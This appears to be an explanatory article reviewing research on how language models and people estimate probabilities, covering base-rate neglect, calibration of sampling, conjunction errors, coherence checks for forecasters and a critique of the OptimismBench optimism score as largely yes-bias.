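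Models reach these answers by a different method from the one that helps people. Araya gave reasoning models a children's puzzle in which a card is next to a cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it isn't. The cat says the card is not there. Out of 100 cases, the card is next to the cat in 90, and the cat falsely says it isn't in 18 of those. The card is elsewhere in the other 10, and the cat truthfully says so in 9. The card is therefore next to the cat in 18 of the 27 cases where the cat says it isn't. The models used counts like these when the prompt told them to, though not consistently. Without that instruction, they reasoned with symbols and formulas. Jhang's results suggest that the choice of method hardly affects accuracy, but a person checking a model's working would find counts easier to follow.

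### The same problem as a story

Jhang suspected that the tables made the problems too easy and ran an exploratory follow-up with eight problems written as short stories. The models had to find the base rate, the hit rate and the false-positive rate in the text. The follow-up used a different set of five models, most of them weaker, and four ran without reasoning. The table gives the average error in percentage points when models gave only an estimate and when they filled in three labelled lines for the starting probability, the shift due to the evidence and the final estimate.

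| Model | Reasoning | Bare estimate | Three labelled lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | on | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | off | 11.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | off | 15.7 | 25.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | off | 24.1 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 26.3 | 27.5 |

The models without reasoning missed by 11 to 26 points on average when they gave a bare estimate, enough to make a minor risk look serious. These figures are rough because they come from only eight stories. Size does not explain the difference, because Nemotron has about as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b. Jhang also had the models answer on unusual scales, such as 0 to 7 or 0 to 23, which adds a conversion step. But Qwen3-8B did even worse on the ordinary percentage scale, where its bare estimates were off by 37 points.

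Qwen3-8B also made the mistake that Talboy and Fuller describe in people. On the percentage scale, 14 of its 32 answers to the stories matched one of the three percentages in the text. On smaller scales it copied less and its average error was lower, which suggested an easy way to reduce the mistake. Jhang then ran a larger, preregistered test on four models without reasoning. With a scale of 0 to 13, the share of responses that repeated a figure from the problem fell from 31% to 1%, partly because a number like 90 can't appear on such a scale, but the average error rose by about 7 points. Models seem to copy because they haven't done the calculation, and preventing copying doesn't make them do it.

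Asking the model to write out the arithmetic works much better. In another preregistered test on the same four models, the average error on Bayesian problems was 5.1 points when the prompt asked only for an estimate and 0.8 points when it asked for the calculation first. Asking for several candidate estimates raised the error to 7.8 points, and asking for weights as well raised it to 10.5.

A model that writes the final number first has to do several multiplications and a division without writing down any intermediate results. If it first writes "90 of the 100 ill people test positive", it can use that figure in the next step. In the last of these tests, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged about 11 tokens when it gave only an estimate and about 178 when it showed its working. Reasoning models write out steps like these by default. The three labelled lines in the story problems asked for conclusions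 rather than a calculation, which may be why they helped only Nemotron.

This probably also explains why Qwen3-8B was almost perfect on the tables but very poor on the stories. The main experiment's prompt asked for the probability on the last line of the answer, so the model could work through the problem first. The story prompts asked directly for the estimate. Because Jhang changed the presentation and the answer format at the same time, the results can't separate their effects.

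Language models now rarely neglect base rates when a problem states every figure and they write out their working. The error returns when they have to answer immediately, especially if the figures are scattered through prose. Jhang did not test the strongest models on the stories, but gpt-oss-120b solved them almost perfectly on a low reasoning setting, so stronger reasoning models would probably solve them too. People who build software on language models often turn reasoning off, or ask for only a number, to save time and money, but for risk estimates the savings are not worth the loss of accuracy.

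### Stating a probability and acting on it

A model's internal probabilities for its next word can be badly wrong even when the probability it states is right. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested this with unfinished sentences. In one, Tommy blindly draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to supply its colour. Red should have a probability of 99/197, or about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

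The researchers generated 165,000 marble problems by varying the numbers, the colours and the order of the colours, along with about 38,000 other problems. They tested twelve models, up to GPT-4o and its contemporaries. They recorded the probability each model assigned to every valid answer, added together variants such as "red" and "Red", and compared the result with the proportions stated in the text.

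Each pair of colours appeared in both orders, which made it possible to tell whether a model was responding to the numbers or to something irrelevant. Regardless of the numbers, GPT-4o-mini often picked the colour that came first, and Llama-3.1-8B often picked the one that came second. Training models to follow instructions made them much more likely to answer with one of the listed colours, but it also concentrated nearly all the probability on a single colour.

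It's debatable whether this is a mistake. If the sentence is a question about which colour is more likely, red is the right answer every time. Lovering and colleagues accept that a single answer can't show a problem, because any one draw is compatible with the correct proportions. The problem appears over many uses. For example, if a city has hundreds of equally good restaurants and a model always recommends the same one, the others lose customers for no reason.

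Later researchers removed the ambiguity by telling models to answer at random in given proportions, and the models still failed. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports the problem in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven other models, which had to answer "1" with a stated probability. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports sending GPT-4o each request of this kind 200 times. At least 98% of the replies to each request were the same, whatever the proportions. When the prompt changed from 70% A and 30% B to the reverse, GPT-4o switched from A to B, so it used the numbers to pick the likelier answer instead of mixing answers in the stated proportions.

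*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, could identify probability distributions and sample from them. For each of five common types of distribution, it correctly identified the type and its parameters at least 90% of the time. But for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, its internal probability of heads was 67.8%. Larger models did no better, and the best fix without further training removed only 19% of the error.

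Further training helped more. Arabi and colleagues had the model answer each prompt many times, then rewarded answers that were too rare in the batch and penalized those that were too common. For example, if a coin should land heads 30% of the time but 60% of the other draws in the batch are heads, another heads earns a penalty proportional to the excess and a tails earns a reward. After one to three hours of training on a single graphics processor, the model's probability of heads for the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times too high.

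The problem is not limited to models from 2024. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a November overview, still lists it among the known failures of language models. But the tests with named models mostly used systems from 2024 and 2025, and Jhang did not test for it, so it isn't clear whether the strongest models of late 2026 have it. A model that can run code can avoid it by calling a random number generator.

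Using a model's internal probability, such as the probability it assigns to the word "yes", as a risk estimate can be misleading. The method is quick and looks more objective than asking the model for an estimate. But in the marble example, using GPT-4o's internal probability would present a nearly even chance as a near-certainty, even though the prompt contained both numbers needed to calculate the chance correctly.

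## Whether probability judgements fit together

A set of probability judgements is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. For example, "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone, "A or B" can't be less probable than A alone, and the probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other can't add up to more than 100%. Coherence doesn't depend on the outcomes, so anyone can check whether a forecast of next year's election is coherent today, although nobody can score its accuracy until the votes are counted.

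The usual argument for coherence is that people whose probabilities are incoherent can be sold bets that lose money whatever happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who puts the Democrats' and the Republicans' chances of winning a US presidential election at 60% each. This forecaster should think 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the Democrats win, and for a matching Republican ticket. A trader can sell the forecaster both tickets for a total of $1.20. At most one can pay out, so the forecaster loses 20 cents if either party wins and the whole $1.20 if neither does.

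The argument shows that the probabilities contain a mistake whoever wins the election, even though real forecasters can refuse such bets and nobody is betting against most doctors' estimates. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) cites a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth. If only two parties can win, giving each 60% produces a squared error of 0.16 for the winner and 0.36 for the loser, or 0.52 in total. Giving each 50% produces 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, whoever wins.

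Coherent probabilities can still be wrong. Someone who gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails is coherent, but both figures are wrong. A forecaster who gives the eventual loser 99% and the winner 1% is also coherent.

### The Linda problem

The best-known test of coherence comes from a 1983 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about Linda, a former philosophy student who is outspoken, bright and politically active. They judge whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second option, but it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Rating "A and B" as more probable than A or than B is called a conjunction error.

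Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, a habit they called the representativeness heuristic. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" makes the description fit her better, even though it also makes the description less likely to be true.

Critics have suggested that people misread the question, perhaps taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, note that the error persists when the question is worded to prevent such misreadings. *Processing Information in Quantum Decision Theory* (2008) likewise concludes that ambiguity in the word "likely" can't explain the error.

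Paying people for correct answers may reduce their errors. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018) describes an experiment in which payment cut the error rate from 58% to 33%. In another experiment, money and feedback helped only when the researchers also simplified the problem. Training in logic reduces errors, but many remain.

Early language models also made the mistake of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3 chose "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller". In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), GPT-3.5 and 20 people judged whether a woman was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. GPT-3.5 chose the artist who likes to read in 18 of 20 runs, as did 10 of the 20 people. The other 10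 people chose "an artist", and all of them explained why it had to be more probable. GPT-3.5 chose "an artist" once and gave a different reason.

### Sound reasoning plus noise

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people do follow the rules of probability, and that random errors of memory make it look as if they don't. In their model, a person estimates the chance of rain by recalling past days and counting the wet ones. Each time, there is a small probability d of misreading the memory, by counting a dry day as wet or a wet day as dry. If the true proportion of wet days in memory is P, the average estimate is

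P + d − 2dP

Noise moves average estimates towards 50%. If d, the chance of misreading a wet day as dry or a dry day as wet, is 10%, rain with a true probability of 5% gets an average estimate of 14%, because there are far more dry days to misread than wet ones. A true probability of 95% gives an average estimate of 86%, and 50% stays at 50%.

It also produces conjunction errors. Suppose someone's memories imply a 5% chance that a woman like Linda is a bank teller and a 4% chance that she is a feminist bank teller. With d at 10%, the average estimates are 14% and 13.2%. Individual estimates vary around these averages, so the estimate for the feminist bank teller will often be higher.

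In this basic version, the average estimate for "A and B" never exceeds the average for A, so errors should occur at most about half the time, but most people get the Linda problem wrong. The theory can predict more errors if memories of compound events are noisier. If the noise rate d rises to 15% for "feminist bank teller" only, the average estimate for that description becomes 17.8%, above the 14% for "bank teller".

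Costello and Watts's best evidence comes from sums in which the noise should cancel out. One of these is a rule called the addition law:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Suppose 30% of days are wet, 50% are cold, 10% are both, and 70% are at least one of the two. Then 30 + 50 − 10 − 70 = 0. If the noise rate d is 10%, the average estimates are 34%, 50%, 18% and 66%. Three of the four are wrong, but 34 + 50 − 18 − 66 is still 0, because noise raises the sum of the two added terms and the sum of the two subtracted terms by the same 4 points.

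The noise doesn't cancel in a sum with two added terms and one subtracted term, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). For example, if the true probabilities are 30%, 40% and 70%, the sum is 30 + 40 − 70 = 0. With a noise rate of 10%, the average estimates give 34 + 42 − 66 = 10, so the error equals the noise rate. In two experiments, Costello and Watts found that people's estimates, combined according to the addition law, averaged close to zero, while several sums with one more added term than subtracted terms were all off by about the same amount. People who relied on resemblance would have no reason to make errors that cancel this way.

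This evidence can't show why estimates shift towards 50%. As Zhu and Griffiths point out, someone who answered 50% to every question would produce a similar pattern, although real people's answers vary. According to a rival theory, the Bayesian sampler, people recall only a few cases and compensate by moving their estimates towards 50%. Its formula for the average estimate has the same form as Costello and Watts's, so averages alone can't distinguish between the two theories.

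### The same sums for language models

Zhu and Griffiths applied these sums to four language models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather on a random day in England in 2025 (such as "rainy" and "cold") and half about politics and society. The models estimated the probability of each event in a pair and of combinations of the two, replying with only a number.

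The models' errors resembled people's. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms were closest to zero, and the error grew with each extra added term. Larger models were more coherent, but none was perfectly coherent. The models' answers to repeated questions varied most for events near 50%, as people's do.

Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian sampler as an explanation because other researchers have argued that training a model to predict the next word teaches it something like Bayesian inference. They acknowledge that their results fit either theory. The models could not write out their working, which the tests of textbook problems showed can matter a great deal.

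### Conjunction errors in newer models

Imannezhad and colleagues compared GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, with participants in a study conducted just before the 2020 US presidential election. The participants each made 78 judgements about how likely Biden and Trump were to win various states, alone and in combination, such as "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri". GPT-5 answered the same questions 553 times, each time in the role of a particular participant with that person's age, sex, education and home state.

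People judged a conjunction more likely than at least one of its parts in 58.5% of their conjunction judgements, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5. The human errors were also worse, with the conjunction rated above both parts in 37% of them, compared with 0.5% of GPT-5's. The researchers counted any excess, however small, so a person who set a slider to 41 for one state and 42 for a pair including that state made an error. The 58.5% is therefore partly due to imprecise use of the slider.

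GPT-5 might have had an unfair advantage because it had probably learned the election results in training. Imannezhad and colleagues tested this by rerunning 100 of the roles with unnamed candidates in the 2028 election. GPT-5's rate of conjunction errors fell to 12.9%, so knowledge of the results doesn't explain its lead. A more important difference is that GPT-5 reasoned before it answered, even though it had the same instructions as the participants to give first impressions. The comparison therefore shows little about how people would do with time to think.

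The study also limited GPT-5's memory to its seven most recent answers, to make it more like a person's. GPT-5 judged single states first, so it could no longer see its estimates for the parts when it judged most of the combinations. Some of the 18.8% may come from that limit. Imannezhad and colleagues did not test other limits.

GPT-5 underrated "A or B" about as often as it overrated "A and B" (18.7% and 18.8%), and the two rates correlated at 0.97 across the 553 roles, compared with 0.03 across the human participants. Imannezhad and colleagues take this as a sign of a single mechanism, which they compare to an early model of judgement that borrows the mathematics of quantum theory. They add that the correlation could be a side effect of GPT-5's low error rates. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5 follows the addition law. Anyone who follows it and rates "A and B" three points above A must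 rate "A or B" three points below B, so the two errors always occur together.

Jhang tested how much it matters whether a model sees related questions together. One experiment used 20 new character sketches in the style of the Linda problem, including one about Tomasz, a keen hiker who keeps a list of every bird species he has seen. Each model estimated the probability of a statement that fit the character, of a less likely statement, of both being true and of either being true. It answered these four questions in separate conversations or in a single one. In a separate conversation, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club.

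Jhang subtracted the estimate for the less likely of two statements from the estimate that both were true. A positive result is a conjunction error. The average difference was higher in separate conversations than in a single one, by 2.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 3.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash on its low reasoning setting, and 3.3 on its high setting. All four gaps are below 5 points, which Jhang had set in advance as the smallest gap that would matter.

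These are averages, so they don't show how often the models made outright errors. Even in separate conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on its high setting rated the conjunction below its less likely part on average, as they should. The two ways of asking could give different results because a model given all four statements uses the relationships between them, or because separate answers vary more at random. Jhang's design can't separate these explanations. In either case, asking related questions in one conversation is an easy way to get figures that fit together.

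### A puzzle and its edited copy

Models may have memorised the Linda problem, as they may have memorised the mammography problem. An October 2026 test of Jev shows how misleading a familiar puzzle can be. Jev is a decision model from TypeSafe AI that chooses from a list of options or rates something on a scale, and returns probabilities instead of text. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026, *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*) gave it the original conjunction puzzle 500 times and an edited version 500 times. Both versions ask whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group.

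Jev answered correctly all 500 times on the original version and incorrectly all 500 times on the edited version. On the edited version, it gave the correct option an average probability of less than 3%.

The 1,000 responses came from only two questions, each repeated many times, so Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 15,000 responses. Jev was wrong in 54% of them. It got eleven scenarios right every time, nine wrong every time, and the rest right only some of the time. It chose correctly 40% of the time when the conjunction was listed first and 52% when it was listed second. In two scenarios, reversing the order changed Jev's answers from always wrong to always right.

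Memorisation would explain the contrast between the original and the edited copy, but Imperatrice and colleagues caution that their results don't establish it. Jev got eleven unfamiliar scenarios right every time, so it doesn't depend entirely on having seen the puzzle before. It may respond to wording that appears in the original but not in the edited copy. To find out, researchers would have to change the original one detail at a time and see where Jev starts to fail.

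Whatever the cause, a correct answer to the Linda problem is now almost no evidence that a model obeys the conjunction rule. This problem affects the earlier results less, because Jhang wrote new sketches and the participants in the election study judged combinations of states. Jev's failures don't carry over to models that reason in text before answering. Those failures matter most to businesses that use a fast model to make many small decisions and feed its probabilities directly into their software.

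### Does coherence predict accuracy?

If coherent forecasters were also the accurate ones, people could pick good forecasters without waiting to see what happened. Paleka and colleagues tested this on language models from 2024. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, had a model generate logically related questions, and applied ten consistency checks to the answers. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A forecaster failed a check if that profit was at least as large as the profit from betting against someone who gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening.

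The table shows five of the checks. The middle columns give the correlation between a forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last column shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed each check on the market questions.

| Check | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures |
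|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% |
| Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| P(A or B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% |

The check in the top row is the best predictor. It requires, for example, that the chance that a government falls, multiplied by the chance that the opposition takes over if it does, equals the chance of both. A forecaster can pass many of the other checks without knowing anything. Answering 50% to everything satisfies the rule about rewording and the rule that the answers to opposite questions add up to 100%. It fails the top check because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

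Coherence over all ten checks correlated with accuracy at 0.62 on the market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam predicted accuracy only slightly less well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and acknowledge that better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts the answers until they fit together. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the system enforced, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved. This doesn't contradict the proof that Zhu and Griffiths cite, which covers the total error across a set of related forecasts, because the error on a single forecast can still rise. When 60% on each of two parties becomes 50% on each,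 the total squared error falls, but the squared error on the winner rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

More recent systems rarely break the simple rules, so researchers need subtler checks. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the example of a system that puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance of it invading Austria at 7%. Those figures break no law of probability, but they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, it will very likely invade Austria. FutureSearch used a model to find and correct such oddities in the forecasts of nine systems, then measured how far the forecasts moved.

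The systems that needed less correction were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Correction moved the forecasts of the most accurate system, built on Claude Opus 5, by an average of 0.96 percentage points per question, and those of the least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5, by 2.04. It also improved the Brier scores of all nine systems by at most 0.003, but only four of the improvements were statistically significant.

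This is a company's study of its own method. Its corrections also rely on knowledge of the world, not just coherence, as in the decision that 7% is too high for Austria. The amount of correction therefore partly measures how far a system's forecasts differ from the reviewing model's judgement. The use of outside knowledge may be why FutureSearch's corrections helped when Paleka and colleagues' mechanical ones did not.

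*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) found that superforecasters did at least as well as ordinary forecasters and students on tests of coherence, including Bayesian problems. But the superforecasters had worked in teams, and the ordinary forecasters had no training in probability, so the difference need not come from talent. Most earlier studies of people had found only a loose connection between coherence and accuracy. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues) argues that some of the best-known of these studies were too small to detect a connection, and measured coherence in a way that let opposite errors cancel. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) have since developed a questionnaire to measure coherence on its own, described in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*.

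Coherence is more useful for combining forecasts than for judging individuals. Several studies gave more weight to people whose answers were more coherent, and Mellers and colleagues report that this made the group's forecasts over 30% more accurate than a simple average. In one experiment that Collins and colleagues reanalysed, students judged the probability of statements such as "Neil Armstrong was the first man to set foot on the moon", the same statement about Buzz Aldrin, and "either Armstrong or Aldrin was". The probabilities of the first two should add up to that of the third.

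A student who knows the answer will give probabilities like 100%, 0% and 100%, which fit together without any effort because the third equals the sum of the first two. A student who is guessing might say 50%, 50% and 60%. The nearest coherent figures are about 37%, 37% and 73%, and the further the student's figures are from these, the less weight the student gets. Coherence is a sign of knowledge here, but in Bayesian problems it contributes directly to getting the right answer, which depends on applying the rules of probability.

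Collins and colleagues found that coherence on one task is a poor guide to accuracy on another, and that giving coherent forecasters much more weight sometimes makes the group less accurate. Weighting also helps less when the question format makes coherence easy, because people who know nothing about the subject can then give coherent probabilities. The same is probably true of language models. Asking a model related questions in one conversation makes its probabilities more coherent, but removes some of the evidence about which forecasts to trust.

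## Estimating a probability when no figure is given

Most questions about risk don't include a base rate. One scenario from a test of language models describes a person who has started exercising at home after work three times a week, and asks how likely the person is to keep it up. The exercises need no equipment and take about twenty minutes, and the first two weeks have gone well, but the person's schedule sometimes changes unpredictably. The scenario gives no figures from which to calculate the probability, so whoever answers has to estimate it from the description.

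Nobody can score the answer against an outcome either, because the person is invented. Researchers can still check whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent, as Cho and Koshiyama (2026) did in *OptimismBench*, the source of the exercise scenario. They can also compare a model's answers with people's, as Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) did in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*.

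### Success and failure, asked separately

OptimismBench, published in July 2026, has 60 short scenarios about study, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and projects at work. For each one, the model estimates the probability that things go well and, in a separate question, the probability that they don't. It answers each question with a whole number from 0 to 100 and a sentence or two of reasoning. Cho and Koshiyama put every question to 16 models from eight companies, five to ten times each.

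The two answers should add up to 100. The benchmark's score for a scenario is the success answer minus what the failure answer implies about success:

score = success − (100 − failure)

In one run, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of not passing. The second figure implies an 80% chance of passing, so the score is 72 − 80 = −8. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive average score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

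The study also included 15 control questions that state a base rate or give enough information to calculate one, such as one about a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. Every model gave the stated figure, and the average score was zero. On the 60 scenarios without a figure, every model's score differed from zero by more than chance would explain. Fourteen scores were positive, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. Two Claude models had negative scores, Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

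These scores are stable. When Cho and Koshiyama tested 17 models in six languages, a model's score typically varied by 1.5 points from one language to another, while different models in the same language varied by 7.2 points. Changing the instructions or the randomness of the output didn't reverse the sign of the score for any model they tried.

It is also easy to read too much into the scores, because each one combines the errors in two answers. On health habits, GPT-5.4-mini scored +19.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −10.2. This 30-point gap covers two questions, so it averages about 15 points per question. Cho and Koshiyama instead conclude that the two models' answers to a question about an exercise routine differ by 30 percentage points.

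### Optimism or yes-bias

The formula simplifies to success + failure − 100, so swapping the two answers doesn't change the score. A model that gives success 80% and failure 30% scores +10, and so does a model that gives success 30% and failure 80%. Cho and Koshiyama open with the example of a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Most readers would call that optimistic, but the formula gives −15, which counts as pessimism.

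The score also misses the most common kind of optimism. Suppose a fair estimate of the exercise routine's chance of success is 60%. An optimist might say 80% for success and 20% for failure. These add up to 100%, so the score is zero. An optimist gets a positive score only by overestimating the chance of success more than they underestimate the chance of failure.

Yes-bias, the tendency to give too high a probability to whatever outcome the question names, produces a positive score much more easily. If a fair estimate of success is 60% and yes-bias adds 5 points to every answer, the model says 65% for success and 45% for failure, and scores +10. It would score the same on scenarios whose outcomes were neither good nor bad.

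The two explanations can be compared using six models' average success and failure answers, which Cho and Koshiyama published from a smaller set of runs. The last column of the table is the midpoint between the success answer and 100 minus the failure answer. If yes-bias adds the same amount to both answers, it cancels out of this midpoint.

| Model | Success answer | Failure answer | Score | Success estimate with yes-bias cancelled |
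|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave failure a higher average probability than success. The gap was 7.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 5.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the "pessimist". Their scores have opposite signs because Gemini's two answers add up to more than 100 and Claude Sonnet's to less. After correction for yes-bias, all six models' average estimates of the chance of success are between 46% and 51%. Their estimates may still differ on individual scenarios, but the averages give little sign that some models are much more optimistic than others.

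Cho and Koshiyama partly accept this. They write that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both answers and so isn't optimistic in the usual sense. But they also call Claude Sonnet's failure estimates nearly accurate and its success estimates too low, because only the failure estimates average close to 50. For invented scenarios, 50 is just the middle of the scale, so an average's distance from it doesn't show which answer is wrong.

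A cleaner test uses outcomes that are neither good nor bad. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) took 160 texts that each fit exactly one of three labels, for example that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B whether it was true that a given label applied and, separately, whether it was true that the label did not apply. Its stated probabilities for the two added up to 105.4% on average, as did those of Jev, the decision model that failed the edited Linda puzzle. Optimism can't explain these totals, because no label is more desirable than another.

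Yes-bias isn't universal, though. Li and colleagues also measured Qwen's internal probabilities of starting its reply with "yes" or "no". By this measure, the probabilities for the same pairs added up to only 73.6% on average, and in 196 of 480 cases the model favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. It also cites Daniel Braun, who tried nearly 38,000 variations of survey-style questions and found a lean towards "no" in English. An ensemble of language models that forecast real events in 2024 leaned towards yes.

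The negative scores of Claude Opus and Sonnet may therefore reflect a mild bias toward answering no. OptimismBench does establish that a model's estimate depends on which outcome the question names, which is a problem for anyone who asks only one of the two questions. The models could also be optimistic, but this score couldn't detect it.

Cho and Koshiyama's additional tests have the same weakness. They had seven models rate how significant the opportunities and the risks in a scenario were. All seven scored between +16 and +42, which Cho and Koshiyama interpreted as optimism. But a new business can have both large opportunities and large risks, so the two ratings need not add up to 100. When the models rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting, six of the seven scored between −13 and −70, meaning they recommended neither option strongly.

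### What people do

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein published a study in which students compared their own chances of various life events with those of their classmates. On the whole, they rated their chances as above average for good events and below average for bad ones. As a group, their chances must be average, so Weinstein could show an optimistic bias without knowing anyone's real chances. The errors for good and bad events have opposite signs, so adding them together would hide much of the bias.

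Weinstein's students were also judging their own futures, whereas the scenarios in OptimismBench are about strangers. Rewording the scenarios to be about "you" or "a close friend" changed the scores of the two models that Cho and Koshiyama tried this on by less than 2 points. The researchers didn't give the scenarios to people, so nobody knows how people would score.

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler introduced in 1994, holds that people judge descriptions of events, so they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the theory predicts that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to about 100%, while their separate probabilities for three or more competing possibilities add up to more than 100%.

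Costello and Watts's theory of random memory errors also predicts that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, because the errors cancel. With three outcomes they don't, so if people misread 10% of their memories, they give three equally likely outcomes 36.7% each, which adds up to 110%. Neither theory explains why a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to 110%, so yes-bias in models isn't simply a copy of this human pattern.

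People don't follow the theories exactly. Imannezhad and colleagues note that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to nearly 100% when a question states the opposite explicitly, but drift from 100% when it is only implied. In the election data they compared with GPT-5, people's probabilities for Trump winning a state and for Biden winning the same state added up to a total that was off from 100% by 25 points on average. This average counts shortfalls and excesses alike, so it doesn't show whether the totals were usually too low or too high.

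The same people also estimated the probability of each of the four possible combinations of winners in a pair of states. These estimates should again add up to 100%, but the totals were off by 125 points on average. A total can't fall more than 100 points short, so many totals must have been far over 100%. Answering 50% for every combination would have put the total only 100 points off.

GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates in a state added up to almost exactly 100%. But its last seven answers were still in its context, so it could have subtracted an earlier answer from 100.

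### Training, warnings and a simple correction

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Cho and Koshiyama ran their 60 scenarios on 11 openly available models before and after this further training, which does not change a model's size or design.

Chat training lowered the scores of all five of Alibaba's Qwen models by 6 to 16 points and raised those of all four of Meta's Llama models by 15 to 41 points. The smallest Llama went from −33.7 to +7.3. A lower score wasn't always better, because the smallest Qwen model was already at −12.4 and fell to −21.4.

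Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Meta's training rewarded helpfulness more and Alibaba's rewarded truthfulness more, but they haven't tested this. Their comparison is also incomplete, because two of the Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time before chat training, and the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini don't release the earlier versions of their models. Still, training that changes how readily a model goes along with a question could plausibly cause yes-bias.

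Warning GPT-5.4 about the problem didn't remove it. Cho and Koshiyama added a line to its instructions saying that AI systems tend to overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones. Its average answer fell by 3.6 points (from 49.5 to 46.0 after rounding), which they count as about a third of its +10 score. That fraction is doubtful because the score adds two answers together, so if both fell by 3.6 points, the score would fall by about 7. A model that took the warning literally would lower its success answers and raise its failure answers, and its score might not change.

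A user can correct for yes-bias by asking how likely an event is to happen and how likely it is not to happen, then taking the midpoint of the two implied probabilities. GPT-5.4's answers of 72% for passing and 20% for not passing imply success rates of 72% and 80%, so the midpoint is 76%. Asking both questions in one conversation should also help. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) notes that forecasting systems usually ask a model about each event separately, so nothing forces the answers to agree.

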